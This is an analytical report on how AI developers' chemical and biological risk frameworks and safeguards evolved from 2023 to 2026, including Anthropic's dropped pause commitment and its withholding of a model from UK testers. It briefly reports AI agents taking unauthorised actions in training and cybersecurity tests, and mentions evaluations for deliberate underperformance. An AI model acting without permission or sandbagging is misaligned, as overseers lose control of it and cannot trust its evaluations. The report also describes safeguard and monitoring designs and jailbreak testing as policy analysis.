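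OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. A model now reaches the High threshold if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help. OpenAI won't release a High model without strong safeguards, and it would halt development of a Critical one until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

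The second version of OpenAI's policy covers less than the first. It moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects. OpenAI also tests biology first and uses the results as indicators for chemistry, so a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could cross the threshold unnoticed. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

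In April 2025 OpenAI still believed that even its best models, without safeguards, could not pose a severe biological risk. That July it rated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and run code for a user, as High in biology. Teran notes in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice.

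OpenAI had concluded that someone making a biological weapon would need weeks or months of help, so it designed its safeguards to look for patterns of use as well as single dangerous questions. The model refuses direct requests for help with weapons and gives only general answers on subjects that also have legitimate uses. Automatic monitors and human reviewers watch for violations, and OpenAI can suspend accounts or call the police. Teran praised these safeguards but did not settle how well they would withstand determined attempts to get around them. The phrase "industry leading" is also a little generous, because Anthropic had taken the same precaution two months earlier.

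OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice, repeats the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3 of a CBRN scale. Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal or minor help, such as giving step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting common failures without being asked. OpenAI now places this routine troubleshooting in tier 1, although the UK government gave troubleshooting as an example of a dangerous capability in 2023.

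### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind had said it was developing biosecurity evaluations and exploring a system of risk categories. In May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, it published its first Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose a severe risk. A model reached a biology level if it significantly helped a non-expert develop known biological threats or an expert develop new ones. The first version had no level for chemical weapons.

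The company took longer to publish anything about its biosecurity tests. *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, a company blog post (Lue, 2024), lists deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning as examples of the company's early research on dangerous capabilities. It mentions biosecurity only in connection with AlphaFold 3, the successor to the company's protein-structure system.

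The second version, which Google DeepMind (2025) adopted on 4 February, widened the biology category to CBRN. The third, from September 2025, set the CBRN threshold at a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer than OpenAI's wording to the harm-based threshold that Siméon Campos wanted in 2023. But it doesn't include a number, so Google DeepMind still has to judge how much harm is severe.

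According to Google DeepMind, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. These are set below the critical levels, much like the buffer thresholds the UK government had recommended. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported in September that CBRN was one of the areas with such levels, so a model can now attract attention before it reaches the main threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, considers the new levels and tighter security an improvement but criticises the thin section on governance and the reliance on the company's own judgement.

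Google DeepMind has now clearly kept its promise on biosecurity evaluations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against both the critical and the tracked CBRN levels. It also covers outside testing and whether the model might have deliberately underperformed. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first withheld Argon from the public.

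### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection

All seven companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month. The table paraphrases the main chemical or biological threshold in each company's first framework.

| Company | First framework | A model crosses the threshold if it gives | Stated consequence |
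| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Pause until safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | People with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat | No release until safeguards lower the rating |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A non-expert significant help with known biological threats | A choice of safeguards |
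| Meta | February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic chemical or biological attack | No release until the risk is lower |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Significant help to someone seeking a CBRN weapon | Safeguards, or a pause if they are not enough |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Material help beyond public research and existing tools | No release without safeguards |
| Inflection | None | | |

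In 2023, Meta wrote that not every model was suitable for open release but gave no criterion for deciding. In its later framework, it promised not to release a model in its "high" risk category and to stop developing one whose risk was critical. However, it counts a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Meta could compare its model with a rival's that runs behind filters and conclude that open release would add no new risk, even though anyone could remove the safeguards from Meta's version. Meta also promised tighter security only as far as was "commercially practicable".

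Amazon changed the most. It did not mention these weapons in 2023 but later set a CBRN threshold. Microsoft, which had largely relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy, wrote its own policy.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and the start-up shifted its focus from its chatbot Pi to business customers. Inflection still signed the Seoul commitments two months later, but it is not on METR's list of published frameworks. It doesn't appear to have published the results of its biosecurity investigation either.

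### Warning other companies

The confidential channel that OpenAI described in 2023 now exists. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Amazon and Meta had joined by then. According to Anthropic (2026), the forum announced plans that year to include more outside organisations.

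Nobody seems to have disclosed whether any company has used the channel to report a chemical or biological finding. The forum could at least publish the number of warnings and how quickly members acted on them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic did slightly more than it had promised on ASL-3 safeguards. It had said it would not release a model that reached ASL-3 without them, and in May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic had ruled out this need for the previous model but could not do so for Opus 4, and that it wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became essential.

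The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of CBRN content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways past them. More than 100 security measures protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take a thief a long time, and staff might notice.

Anthropic designed these safeguards to block long, multi-step help and "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that repeatedly defeat the safeguards. It did not try to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of sarin. This approach fits its written 2023 policy better than Dario Amodei's claim at Bletchley that an ASL-3 model must never produce dangerous information.

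By then, Anthropic had removed several of the policy's original details. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists them:

- In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure, and lengthened the longest gap between full tests from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.
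- On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The first change is easy to defend, because Anthropic had no way of measuring the buffer for biology. Anthropic justified the third by arguing that a terrorist is more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal a model through an employee. That argument is reasonable, but the company narrowed the requirement eight days before having to meet it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique posted that month, covers the ASL-3 activation and the company's earlier promises.

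*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a large gap in the safeguards. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people used these platforms to chat with models and rate their answers, producing around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these workers, often poorly, and Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

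Anthropic later had a Claude model search the exchanges for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. These figures suggest little harm was done, if the search caught most of the dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's policy allowed different safeguards for trusted users, but only with access controls and monitoring. The contractors were poorly vetted and nobody monitored their conversations, so the company fell short of its own standard for eleven months.

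Anthropic has since met one related goal before its January 2027 deadline. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to find everything that participants in Anthropic's public bounty scheme could.

### The end of the pause commitment

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

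The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and to use it. It crosses the second if it can significantly help stronger attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, to do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, and OpenAI had removed them from its own the year before.

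For the first threshold, Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as those of ASL-3. For the second, it promised to extend similar safeguards to more uses of its models and advise governments on the threat. It recommended that the industry make models secure against well-resourced attackers, but did not commit to doing so alone. The lack of a commitment soon mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic placed the model below the second threshold, but thought it could help such attackers if it lacked safeguards.

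Anthropic did retain a promise to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if all of them have strong safety measures. But the promise applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. A model could be dangerously good at virology without meeting that definition.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no single company could provide some of the security needed for future models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed executive asking why the company should make unilateral commitments "if competitors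 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled whether it was. Anthropic was conceding that it lacked the testable thresholds the UK government had asked for in 2023.

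Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the think tank researchers Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They write that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took a danger seriously, whereas a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release would get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

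Williams and Freund still came to a more positive view. They had never thought a pause was likely, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy also had an escape clause, which covered only an extreme emergency in 2023 but from 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred honest limits to promises nobody intends to keep, and they welcomed the new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months.

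On biology, Anthropic's argument from ambiguity is stronger than its argument from competition. Anthropic said that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and careless rivals overtook it, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Its rivals had committed to less from the start. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had made some of its safeguards depend on what other companies did, and OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors two months later.

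Anthropic has kept revising its policy. It lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current. The changes noted in its *Risk Report* (2026) include an updated threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, so anyone checking a model against Anthropic's threshold has to specify the date of the version they are using.

### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic paused some of its work in 2026 anyway. Axios reported in September that Anthropic had briefly stopped some training and cybersecurity tests after its agents acted without permission (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan wrote that the delay covered training as well as release, and that Amodei called it proactive, not a response to an incident (*Anthropic hits pause on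 the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

Part of the announcement may concern biology. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable ones. Anthropic uses such classifiers against biological weapons, but also against hacking, which was Johnson's main example, so it would be an overstatement to call this the first pause over a biological threshold.

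Still, the delay is close to what the 2023 policy would have required, except that Anthropic can now end it whenever it likes without breaking a promise. Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading on a short delay is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that share prices will always fall when a company slows down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and called for laws to control its pace.

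### Access for the UK's testers

At Bletchley, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. For almost three years, this arrangement worked fairly well for the UK. By early 2025, OpenAI had reported that American and British government testers had evaluated its o1 models. In September 2025, Anthropic said that it gave government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards for them to attack.

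Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that similar American organisations had access, and that this was the first Anthropic model the institute had not been given before release. A government spokesperson responded that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

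Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, but it lets vetted researchers do sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Fable blocks (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The omission matters for biology because the institute had no chance to test the less restricted version while Anthropic could still easily change its safeguards.

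Anthropic has not explained its decision. UK officials suspected growing protectionism among American companies. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, so the company may have been cautious about sending a new one abroad. But Ticong points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected American organisations. Weeks before the release, the institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its cybersecurity tests. This may have strained relations, though nobody has shown a connection.

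Whatever the reason, Anthropic broke no British law. The government still depends on the companies' permission to test models before release.

### Promises that are now law

California and the EU have turned some of the voluntary promises into legal requirements. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Its code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, includes CBRN among those risks. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the act.

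OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents cover more than their voluntary ones. Both legal documents include nuclear and radiological risks, which the companies had dropped from their main policies. OpenAI's governance framework also counts an incident as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas its voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The lower threshold is particularly relevant to chemical weapons because a poison gas attack could kill a hundred people, far fewer than the voluntary framework's threshold.

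Neither law specifies exactly how much biological or chemical uplift is too much. Developers still choose their own thresholds, and SB 53 mainly requires them to follow what they have written. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate framework, published in December 2025, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. That is probably why it could drop its pause commitment two months later without legal difficulty. The UK, which requested the companies' policies, has no comparable law.

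### What did the request cause?

The companies published their answers in October 2023 because the UK asked for them. It is much harder to say whether the request changed what they did afterwards.

The UK's request almost certainly did not prompt Anthropic's policy, which was already in force when the company replied. METR had introduced the idea of such policies earlier in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum and the White House commitment to test for biological and chemical risks also predate the request.

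OpenAI is the company most likely to have been directly influenced by the UK's request. It announced its Preparedness team in a post written for the summit and published its framework seven weeks later. The request probably affected when OpenAI made its plans public, and perhaps how quickly it finished them. But Anthropic claims some of the credit, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own. That timing fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight.

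The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a footnote on the wider discussion that informed it, which cites Emerging Processes first, then work from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. So the UK's list was still in use two years later, as one influence among several. OpenAI's governance framework credits METR's proposal and industry practice, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework acknowledges ideas from Anthropic and Meta.

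The Seoul commitments explain why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies much better than the UK's request does. None of the three had described a finished policy in 2023, and all of them published one in the month the commitments set as the deadline. The UK co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, so its diplomacy probably did have an effect, but through a specific promise with a deadline. Even with that promise, Inflection did not produce a framework after its circumstances changed.

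Later events influenced the safeguards more than the UK's letter did. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened theirs in 2025 because their models had become good enough at biology to worry them, and they would probably have done so without the letter. Anthropic says competition has since created pressure to loosen safeguards, while laws in California and the EU have made it harder for any large developer to have no policy.
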